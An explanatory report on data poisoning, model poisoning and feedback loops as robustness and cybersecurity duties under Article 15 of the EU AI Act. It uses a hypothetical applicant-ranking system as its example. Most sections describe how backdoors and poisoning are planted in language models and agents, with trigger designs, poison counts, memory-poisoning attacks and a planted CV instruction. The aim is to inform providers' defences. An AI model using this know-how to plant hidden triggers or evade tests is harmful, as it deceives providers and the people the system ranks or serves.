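# Data poisoning, model poisoning and feedback loops in AI systems, and what robustness duties require of providers

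## What are the three risks, and where does the law name them?

Data poisoning, model poisoning and feedback loops can each make an AI system behave badly. In data poisoning, someone tampers with a model's training data to change what it learns. In model poisoning, someone instead tampers with the model itself, or with a pre-trained part or training update that goes into it. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs influence the data it later receives or learns from, which can happen without an attacker. Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, mentions all three in its requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

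A modern AI model runs on a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules that someone wrote out. Training adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model gets an example wrong, and after enough examples they capture whatever patterns the examples contained. Some of those patterns reflect the world, but others may be there because an attacker planted them or because an earlier version of the same system influenced what people did. Training treats all these patterns alike, so the origin of the data and weights matters a great deal, and reading the program code will not settle whether a model is sound.

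### From pre-training to retraining

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data, which for the leading models means an immense number of examples from across the internet. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language or images but has not yet been adapted to a particular task. Next, developers fine-tune the model by training it on a smaller set of examples for the task, such as radiological images, or by rewarding it for outputs that people prefer. They then connect it to other software, such as a user interface or a filter, to make a complete system, and deploy that system by making it available for real use.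 After deployment, they monitor its performance and update it, often by fine-tuning it again. Later training on newly gathered data is usually called retraining.

Different organisations often carry out different stages. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company that wants a tool for one narrow task will often start from a base model that someone else trained. The stages also form a loop, because much of the data used to update a system is collected while it is in use.

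Not every system goes through every stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) observed that most industrial applications still use predictive AI, which sorts cases into categories or estimates a number. A developer can skip pre-training and train such a model in one go on data for its task. The other stages still apply.

| Stage | What happens to the model | Which risk can enter |
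|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | It learns general patterns from a huge, mostly public collection of data | Data poisoning, through tampered material in the collection |
| Handover | A company downloads or buys the base model | Model poisoning, if someone tampered with the model beforehand |
| Fine-tuning | It learns a task from a smaller data set | Data poisoning, through the task data |
| Deployment | Its weights usually stay fixed while people act on its outputs | A feedback loop, as those actions change the data the system meets next |
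| Retraining | It learns from data gathered during use | A feedback loop, now written into the weights; data poisoning again; model poisoning, through a tampered update |

NIST classes both data poisoning and model poisoning as training-time attacks, unlike adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a finished, untampered model err. Some poisoning attacks degrade a model's performance across the board, which the provider will probably notice. Others are harder to notice because they leave general performance intact and change the output only in the cases the attacker cares about. One example is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal called the trigger. A single word or phrase can be enough to serve as the trigger. Anyone who tests the model without knowing the trigger is likely to see it behave normally.

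Model poisoning typically happens in two settings. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, and a dishonest participant can send a tampered update. In the supply chain, someone tampers with the model at a supplier before it reaches the company that will use it.

Feedback loops can occur without retraining, although retraining makes them more persistent. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of film recommendations that change viewers' tastes, which then influence later recommendations. The model can become less suited to an audience it helped to change, even while its weights stay the same. If the developer then retrains it on that audience's behaviour, the next version learns partly from the effects of the system's earlier recommendations.

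### Robustness on one side, cybersecurity on the other

Article 15 starts with a general requirement that high-risk systems reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and, in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

Paragraph 4, on robustness, covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. For systems that keep learning after release, it adds a duty to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of "possibly biased outputs ...". Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers resilience against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter how a system behaves. Its list of threats includes attempts to "manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)" and attacks on "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)". The model poisoning wording fits the supply chain better than federated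 learning, but this probably matters little because Nolte and colleagues read the list as non-exhaustive.

The Act sorts the three risks by whether there is an attacker. Robustness covers unintentional causes, including feedback loops, while cybersecurity covers deliberate ones, including both kinds of poisoning. This will confuse readers who move between legal and technical texts, because machine-learning researchers use "adversarial robustness" for resistance to attacks. According to Nolte and colleagues, the 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds also put resilience to attack under technical robustness, and the Commission's first draft of the Act was the first official document to move it to cybersecurity. The EU's separate Cybersecurity Act, by contrast, counts accidental causes among cyber threats.

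Security researchers study poisoning, while most work on biased outputs in feedback loops appears in the fairness literature. NIST's taxonomy, for instance, excludes failures that involve no adversary. A provider that assigns Article 15 to its security team may therefore cover paragraph 5 well but do very little about feedback loops.

One data set can also have both problems. If newly gathered data lean heavily towards a certain kind of case, an attacker may have inserted those cases, or the system's own earlier outputs may have attracted them. The provider may have to investigate for some time before it knows which.

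In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) broke Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 requirements, which four raters then sorted. Only 27 directly addressed a risk specific to AI, and the others concerned processes and documentation. The team also derived a list of 40 risk sources, with separate entries for feedback loops under Article 15(4) and for data poisoning and model poisoning under Article 15(5). The figure of 27 is somewhat uncertain, since the raters shared an employer and a professional background and agreed least on this category. The placement of the three risks is more certain because the Act names them explicitly.

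It is unclear exactly which systems the sentence on feedback loops covers. It applies to those that "continue to learn" after release, and Nolte and colleagues take this to mean online learning, in which a model keeps updating itself from a stream of data. They add that a fixed model affected by a feedback loop may still fail the general accuracy requirement in paragraph 1. A system that its developer retrains at intervals falls between these cases, and it would be unwise to assume that it is exempt.

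### An example: ranking job applicants

These duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The Act applies its strict product requirements to high-risk systems, which are either part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or used in a listed sensitive area, such as employment or credit.

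A hypothetical company sells software that ranks job applicants. It downloads a language model whose developer has published the weights, then fine-tunes it on old applications and records of whom the employer chose. Employers run new applications through the system and get a ranked list. Their recruiters read the list and decide whom to interview, but they are free to ignore the ranking. Every quarter, the company retrains the model on the recruiters' choices.

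The company is the provider, even though someone else trained the language model. Each employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The system is clearly high-risk, because the Act's list of sensitive uses, *Annex III*, includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the same classification to a very similar product, a matching and ranking tool that can draw on historical hiring data. That tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions. The requirements apply to systems of this kind from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing.

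All three risks could reach this system. Data poisoning could happen if someone with access to the hiring records, or able to slip enough doctored applications into a quarter's data, taught the model to favour CVs that contain a certain phrase. Model poisoning could happen before the company was involved, if the downloaded language model already contained a backdoor. NIST reports that researchers have found backdoors that persist through later fine-tuning. A feedback loop could arise even if everyone acted in good faith. Recruiters who mostly pick from the top of the list make choices that partly repeat the ranking, and those choices become the next quarter's training data.

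*Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an engineering guide to Article 15, explains feedback loops with almost the same case. In its example, a hiring assistant is biased against applicants from one demographic group and lowers their chances, and retraining on its output amplifies the bias. The guide offers this as an illustration, without measurements. The strength of the effect in a real system would depend on how closely recruiters follow the list.

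The provider would have to show that the system was sound at release and that it remains sound. To show that it was sound at release, the provider needs evidence of where the language model came from, who could have altered the hiring records, and how the finished system behaves. A good score on test applications is evidence only of how the system behaves, and it is incomplete because a backdoor doesn't affect the score if none of those applications contains the trigger.

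Showing that the system stays sound is harder. With quarterly retraining, the provider releases four new versions a year, each trained partly on data that did not exist when the first version passed its tests. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent" performance, and suggest that low variance in a performance measure over time could count as consistency. For the hiring system, low variance could be badly misleading. If the provider scores each version by how well it predicts recruiters' choices, and recruiters increasingly follow the ranking, the score will hold steady or rise while the ranking gets no better at finding people who can do the job.

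## How does poisoning differ from an adversarial example?

Using an adversarial example, also called evasion, can produce the same wrong answer as poisoning the training data. A provider needs to know which has happened, because rejecting a bad input does not fix a model that learned from bad data.

### One search, or a search with training inside it

Researchers write both attacks as optimisation problems. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, which are mostly its weights, and $f_\theta(x)$ for its answer on an input $x$. In evasion, $\theta$ stays fixed. The attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the model give some chosen answer $t$:

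$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_\theta(x+\delta)=t$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ measures the size of the change. NIST traces this version to the researchers who coined the term "adversarial example".

In poisoning, the parameters are no longer fixed. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, give a formula that, with one symbol dropped, reads:

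$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L(\mathcal{V},\theta^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^\star\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta},\theta)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training. The attacker has mixed examples $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$ into the provider's clean data $\mathcal{D}$ without the provider's knowledge, and training finds the parameters $\theta^\star$ that best fit the mixture. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses, from the available manipulations $\Delta$, the one whose resulting parameters produce the most error $L$ on clean examples $\mathcal{V}$.

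This is a two-level (or bilevel) optimisation, because the attacker must train a model on each candidate poison to measure its effect exactly. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), an earlier review, gradient-based poisoning takes far more computation than evasion because the attacker has to retrain the classifier repeatedly. Attackers therefore use approximations against large neural networks. *Witches' Brew* (2020), for example, picks poison that pushes the parameters in roughly the direction the attacker wants during training.

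The computation needed to optimise a poisoning attack may not protect anyone, though. Some effective attacks involve no optimisation, and attacks on simple models need very little.

### The two attacks on a model small enough to train by hand

Suppose a classifier sorts cases into a low class and a high class using a single number. It has ten training points in each class, with means of 2 and 8. Training computes the two means and puts the threshold halfway between them, at 5.

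In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a case's value from 4.8 to 5.1, so the model puts it in the high class instead of the low class. This changes the result for that case only. The threshold is still 5, so the model correctly classifies the next unaltered case at 4.8.

A poisoning attacker gets in before training and adds two points with the value 20, both labelled as low. The low class now has twelve points, and its mean becomes

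$$\frac{10\times 2+2\times 20}{12}=5$$

The threshold moves to $(5+8)/2=6.5$. The model will then wrongly put every later case between 5 and 6.5 in the low class. The attacker never touches those cases and doesn't need to know that they exist.

In this example, the attacker's choice of the value 20 is one level of the formula, and the provider's averaging, which turns that value into a new threshold, is the other. Because the averaging is one line of arithmetic, the attacker can work out the answer directly. Cinà and colleagues report in *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) that a simple heuristic does well against linear classifiers and needs less computation than bilevel optimisation.

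A basic check for outliers would also find the value 20. An attacker who wanted points that looked ordinary apart from their labels could use the value 8 instead, but would need ten such points to reach the same threshold.

| | Evasion | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training, when a case comes up | Before or during training, perhaps months before any harm |
| What the attacker needs | Control of the input, and usually either knowledge of the model or a chance to query it | A way to get examples or labels into the training data |
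| How long it lasts | As long as the altered input is in use | Until someone retrains, repairs or withdraws the model |
| Which cases it affects | Those the attacker alters | Any case whose answer depends on the changed parameters |
| How to undo it | Discard the input and decide the case again, though the weakness remains | Remove the poison and retrain, or go back to a clean earlier version |

Deleting poisoned records from storage does not by itself change a model that has already learned from them. In the small example, the provider has to delete the two points and then recompute the means.

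In practice, the two attacks probably differ most in the access they require. NIST reports that recent evasion techniques can succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries to a model whose internals the attacker can't see. It considers poisoning harder to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. Poisoning doesn't require the attacker to be present, however, whereas *The Hammer and the Nut* points out that evasion may be impossible where staff watch the input, as at a security checkpoint.

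The number of affected cases is a less clear difference between poisoning and adversarial examples. NIST describes "universal" perturbations, which are single fixed changes that fool an image classifier when added to most images. The attacker still has to add the change to each image, whereas a threshold moved by poisoning applies to everyone.

### What the poisoner is trying to achieve

NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Poisoning can serve several goals.

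**Availability poisoning** lowers a system's overall performance until it is no longer worth using. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers created training emails marked as spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filters then started to block legitimate messages. Availability poisoning is the maximisation problem above, and NIST notes that standard performance measures usually reveal it. It is also hard to carry out against a large neural network. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues found that existing attacks assumed the attacker controlled a large fraction of the training data, and doubted that many attackers could get that much control.

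**Targeted poisoning** goes after chosen cases and leaves the rest alone. The attacker's half of the formula becomes

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L(\mathcal{V},\theta^\star)+L(\mathcal{V}_t,\theta^\star)$$

where $\mathcal{V}_t$ contains the target cases, paired with the answers the attacker wants. The sign has changed. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, describes the result as a min-min problem, in which attacker and provider are both minimising. The first term is the model's error on clean data, so the attacker is now actively trying to keep the model accurate.

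The targets can be a few inputs or a group of similar ones, which NIST calls a subpopulation. The moved threshold is close to a subpopulation attack because it harms only the cases between 5 and 6.5. If 2% of the provider's test cases fall in that band, accuracy drops by two percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation between versions.

In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker makes small changes to examples whose labels are correct, so checking the labels may not help either. This suits settings where the attacker can submit material but someone else labels it, such as malware detection, where anti-virus tools often supply the labels.

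**Backdoor poisoning** ties the attacker's chosen answer to a trigger. In BadNets, the first such attack (2017), researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Among the attacks NIST surveys for predictive AI, backdoors are the only ones that need control over both the training data and the input at the time of use. *Witches' Brew* describes a trade-off in which a targeted poisoner has to choose the victims in advance, while a backdoor attacker can choose them later but must get the trigger into the input.

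That second requirement disappears if the trigger is something people write anyway, such as a company's name, because ordinary users will then activate the backdoor. NIST's categories overlap here. In its chapter on generative AI, NIST classifies poisoning that affects queries containing a particular word or phrase as targeted poisoning, even though it calls the word a trigger.

Model poisoning can produce any of these effects too.

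NIST also lists a few real incidents. In 2016, Microsoft took down Tay, a chatbot that kept learning from its Twitter conversations, less than 24 hours after releasing it. Attackers sent millions of emails to weaken Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted many near-identical samples of one ransomware family to the scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family. The attackers relied on all three systems still learning from new data after release. The applicant-ranking company from the earlier example retrains its system every quarter, so attackers could exploit it in the same way, but more slowly.

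### Why a backdoor looks like evasion, and why accuracy tests miss it

At the moment of use, a backdoor attack is hard to tell from evasion. In both, someone adds a sticker to a road sign or a phrase to a CV, and the model gets it wrong. You can't tell from a single incident whether the attacker exploited a weakness left by normal training or one that someone had planted. *Witches' Brew* therefore describes backdoors as an intermediary between data poisoning and evasion.

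The provider still has to find out whether a failure came from evasion or a backdoor, because the remedies differ. After evasion, the provider may want to make the model less sensitive to small changes in its input. After a backdoor, it also has to find out how the poison got in, what else came in with it, and which other versions of the model learned from the same data.

The threshold classifier is too simple to have a well-hidden backdoor. It has only one threshold, so an attacker who wants a case at 6 to come out as low must also change the answer for everything between 5 and 6. Suppose every case also has a second number, which is 0 in all honest records, and the attacker adds training points with a first number of 8, a second number of 1 and the label low. A model that can weigh both numbers can fit all of these points by keeping the threshold at 5 and subtracting a large amount whenever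 the second number is 1. It then classifies honest cases exactly as before, but labels any case low if its second number is 1.

Large neural networks have room for many such exceptions. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) compares the effect to gerrymandering, because the network bends its decision boundary around the attacker's chosen images and behaves normally on validation data. Even a test set that contains the trigger may reveal little, because accuracy is an average. If five of 10,000 test inputs contained the trigger and the model got all five wrong, accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points.

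An attacker who plants a backdoor has good reason to keep the model accurate. Cinà and colleagues consider a customer who gives an outside firm its data and pays it to train a model. A dishonest firm must still deliver high accuracy, or the customer will reject the model before the backdoor can be used. We should therefore expect a good score from both a clean model and a competently poisoned one.

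For this reason, researchers who study backdoors also measure the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which a planted attack has its intended effect. They know which inputs to test because they planted the trigger, but a provider that suspects a backdoor doesn't know this.

### Planted documents and memories

Many newer systems use material that was not in their training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents for each request and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, may also keep a memory between sessions. An attacker who plants content in the collection or the memory can influence many later answers without changing the model's weights.

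The same text can serve three different attacks, depending on where the damage lasts. Suppose a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV that tells the ranking system to put that CV first. If the model follows the instruction when it reads the CV, this is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the system will later read. If the employer stores the CV in a library of exemplary applications, which the system consults when it ranks other people, the CV becomes a poisoned retrieval document. If the CV and its undeserved success end up in the next quarter's training set, this is data poisoning.

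By the formal definitions, planted documents and memories count as evasion, since $\theta$ is fixed and the attacker changes part of the input, but they persist more like poison. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, writes the material an agent retrieves before session $t$ as $c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the user's request, $M_{t-1}$ is the memory left by the previous session and $\rho$ is the search method. The attacker adds text once, to one thing the agent reads in one session. The agent's own memory system then carries the effect into later sessions, much as the provider's own training carries the effect of poisoned data into the model.

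Some of these attacks also behave like backdoors. Some harmful memories are recognisable when the agent stores them. *MemPoison* (2026) distinguishes these from two kinds that are harder to catch, memories split across several harmless-looking records and dormant memories that do harm only in a particular context. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), when the planted memory was meant to change how the model responded, the memory system retrieved it for 90–95% of queries close to the attacker's goal but only 3–8% of distant ones. A provider that tested the agent on unrelated tasks would seldom trigger the planted memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) scores storage and recall separately, because an agent can store a planted instruction without retrieving it.

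Attackers may not need much access. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries to plant records in memory, without direct write access. Attackers got their records stored 98.2% of the time and achieved their final aim in 76.8% of attempts on average.

Researchers don't agree on what to call attacks that corrupt an AI system's memory or retrieval sources. The agentic security survey uses "poisoning" for these attacks as well as for corrupted training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) counts planted memories among the backdoors that attackers add after pre-training. NIST classifies poisoned retrieval collections as indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls a resource the model reads rather than its training data.

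NIST's choice seems more useful because it keeps "data poisoning" for attacks that end up in the weights. When the attack is only in a planted document, deleting the document and any copies removes it. But an attack on what an agent reads can also end up in the weights of a later model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studies models trained on recordings of an agent at work. An attacker who tampers with the agent's surroundings during recording can plant a backdoor in the new model without access to the training pipeline.

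### What the Act and the draft standard count as data poisoning

Article 15(5) of the AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's page, describes data poisoning as an attack on the training data set. It lists adversarial examples separately, as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Act defines training data as data used to train an AI system by "fitting its learnable parameters", and input data as data the system receives or acquires and bases its output on. Under those definitions, a retrieved document is input data, so planting one is closer to an adversarial example than to data poisoning.

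The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is less consistent. Its scope clause repeats the Act's wording about the training data set. But its definition of a data poisoning attack, adapted from a draft international standard, starts with training data and then adds "including poisoning of data used during inference" (while the finished model is running) or during retrieval. The draft defines indirect prompt injection separately and lists retrieved information as one possible source. A planted document that contains instructions therefore fits both definitions.

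The wider definition of data poisoning fills a gap. Suppose the planted document contains no instructions, only a false statement that a certain qualification is no longer valid. The draft limits prompt injection to attacks that embed instructions, so this document doesn't qualify. It isn't an adversarial example either, which the draft describes as a "small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input". Without the wider definition, only the draft's very loose definition of model evasion would cover it.

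The distinction seems to matter very little to whether a provider has a duty at all, because paragraph 5 probably also covers attacks it doesn't list. Nolte and colleagues, for instance, treat jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety restrictions) as a cybersecurity issue, although the paragraph doesn't mention jailbreaks.

The definition matters more for what the provider has to do, because the draft has separate measures and tests for each threat. A provider that reads "data poisoning" narrowly might check where its training data came from, test the model before release and stop there. On the wider reading, it would also have to protect a document collection that changes every day. In the hiring example, the employer may add the documents long after the provider's tests. The provider can't inspect those documents in advance, but it can restrict who may add them, record which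 ones influenced each ranking and make them easy to remove. The draft is still out for comment, and the final definition may differ.

Agents with memory fit the Act's assumptions even less well. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly treats a system's risks as fairly stable once it is in use. An agent's memory can change its behaviour every day while its weights stay as the provider tested them. A provider that finds a planted memory can delete it, but should first check whether it has retrained the model on anything the agent did while that memory was there.

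## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

For a long time, researchers mostly described the amount of poison an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. They would tamper with 0.1% of the data, for instance, and report what happened. If attackers need a fixed percentage, the largest models should be the hardest to poison, because developers train them on the most data. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter. A model with 13 billion parameters would then learn from 260 billion tokens, and an attacker who needed 0.1% of them would have to get 260 million poisoned tokens past the developer.

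In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that this assumption did not hold for the backdoors they planted. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

### The 250-document experiment

The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, trained language models from scratch at four sizes. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. For the two smallest sizes, it also tried half and double the usual amount of clean data. It trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

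The backdoor made a model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then random tokens. To test a model, the team gave it 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled output. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

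The table shows how far apart the two ways of counting are. It uses the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents an attacker would need at 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
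| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the attack worked about equally well on both. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned data.

In a second experiment, the team tested a different backdoor by continuing to train a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The poisoned data taught it to switch from English to German after three Latin-looking words. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack needed somewhat more examples when they were packed closely together. The team suspects that poisoned examples have to appear in a certain number of separate weight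 updates for the attack to work.

### Fine-tuning takes tens of examples

Many providers never pre-train a model, so the fine-tuning results probably matter more to them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the percentage. The team fitted a formula to the results, where $n$ is the size of the fine-tuning set and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples in it:

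$$\text{attack success rate}\approx 0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Two data sets of different sizes give the same success rate when $0.86^{\beta}\ln n$ is the same for both. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies $\ln n$ by 5/3, so the attacker has to raise $\beta$ by

$$\frac{\ln(5/3)}{-\ln 0.86}\approx 3.4$$

By this formula, if the dataset is a hundred times larger, the attacker needs three or four more poisoned examples. The exact formula is not very reliable, since the team warns that many other functions would fit the same points. But the raw results show much the same pattern. When the team used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo the German backdoor, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the full set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

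However, the number of poisoned examples needed varies with how the model is trained. In the same setting, with 1,000 examples in total, 80% success took between 20 and 90 poisoned examples depending on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. A provider's ordinary training choices can therefore matter more than the size of its data set.

Poisoned training answers can also look harmless. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) paired harmful requests that contained a trigger word with the one-word answer "Sure", so a reviewer searching the answers for dangerous content would have found none. After fine-tuning on data that included about 50 such examples, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters often complied with new harmful requests that contained the trigger. The total number of fine-tuning examples, from 1,000 to 10,000, made little difference.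 GPT-3.5 mostly answered "Sure" and stopped.

### Do more useful attacks need more poison?

The main limit of the 250-document result is that the planted behaviour was simple. The models were taught to produce gibberish, which is about the easiest behaviour to plant because any useless output will do. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. They also tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, well below the size of the largest models.

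They also did not show that their backdoors would survive the training that turns a base model into a product. When they trained the German-switching models to answer German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero in the open model. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. The test favoured the defender, however, because the extra training directly opposed the planted behaviour. A provider that doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose its training data so well.

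*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour under more realistic later training. The backdoor was meant to make an AI agent download and run a script from the attacker's address. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used three further rounds of training, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

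The backdoor survived, and when the trigger was present, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. The trigger in these tests was a file path containing a company's name, which an employee of that company might type in ordinary work. A rare string of symbols worked much less well, at 10.5% for the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on general ability (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size). Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than ones that imitated a conversation with an agent, which makes them harder to filter out by format.

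These numbers are alarming, but they required poisoning 0.1% of the training data, which is about 500,000 documents at the study's document length. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, using the rare-string trigger. The command then appeared for only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That result comes from a single training run.

Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. The two studies differ in trigger, model size and later training, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the amount of poisoned data an attack needs depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do, and that "250 documents" is best read as the amount needed for a very simple backdoor.

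### Poison without a trigger

Some attackers might want a model to give wrong answers to everyone. A team at New York University tested this kind of attack with medical misinformation in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, the team simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models.

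Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes a study in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The misinformation came from 2,000 articles that another AI model wrote for $5. Tangermann's headline calls the whole model "compromised", which is too strong for a 4.8% increase. The usual benchmarks didn't detect the poisoning, which seems more worrying than the size of the effect, because a hospital that relied on them would have had no reason to reject the model.

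Effects like this may also fade after fine-tuning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised the share of test cases in which the model preferred the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7%. After they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, the share was 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. Even with a hundred times as much poison, it was 54.0% after fine-tuning.

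In this study, larger models lost more of the effect during fine-tuning than smaller ones did, but in the agent study they kept more of it. Nobody has reconciled the two results. One explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning keeps exercising the behaviour that untriggered poison has changed, but never exercises behaviour that appears only with a trigger. If so, backdoors would last longer than untriggered poison, as well as being harder to notice.

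### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Extra clean data made little difference in the 250-document experiment, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports settings in which adding clean data made the poison's effect much stronger.

In the main experiment, researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and the rate was at most 4% even with 20 times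 as many poisoned lists.

Lists of numbers can pass on a habit of answering in German through a known effect called subliminal learning, which requires the two models to share the same starting weights. But clean data can also strengthen the effect of poisoned data without subliminal learning. The team trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The classifier then misread 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. After the team added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data, it misread 60.5% as 7.

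The proposed explanation is fairly intuitive. Every poisoned list has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (Michael), and the model can't tell which of them goes with German. By default it attributes German to the task, so nothing unusual happens in normal conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves Michael as the only explanation. The team expresses this in a formula for $L$, the fraction of the planted trait that appears when the trigger is present:

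$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is to make the model link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give $L\approx 0.03$ on their own and $L\approx 0.76$ with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. With only 50 poisoned examples, $L$ stays near 0.03 however much clean data there is. The attacker therefore still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 in the German experiment.

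The formula is a simplification and doesn't account for every result. For example, one model learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. The experiments also used small models, and nobody has tested the effect in pre-training. The effect was weaker for a harmful behaviour. Examples of cheating on tasks, given under a prompt that invited cheating, produced misaligned answers 6.7% of the time on their own and 15.7% when mixed with clean examples.

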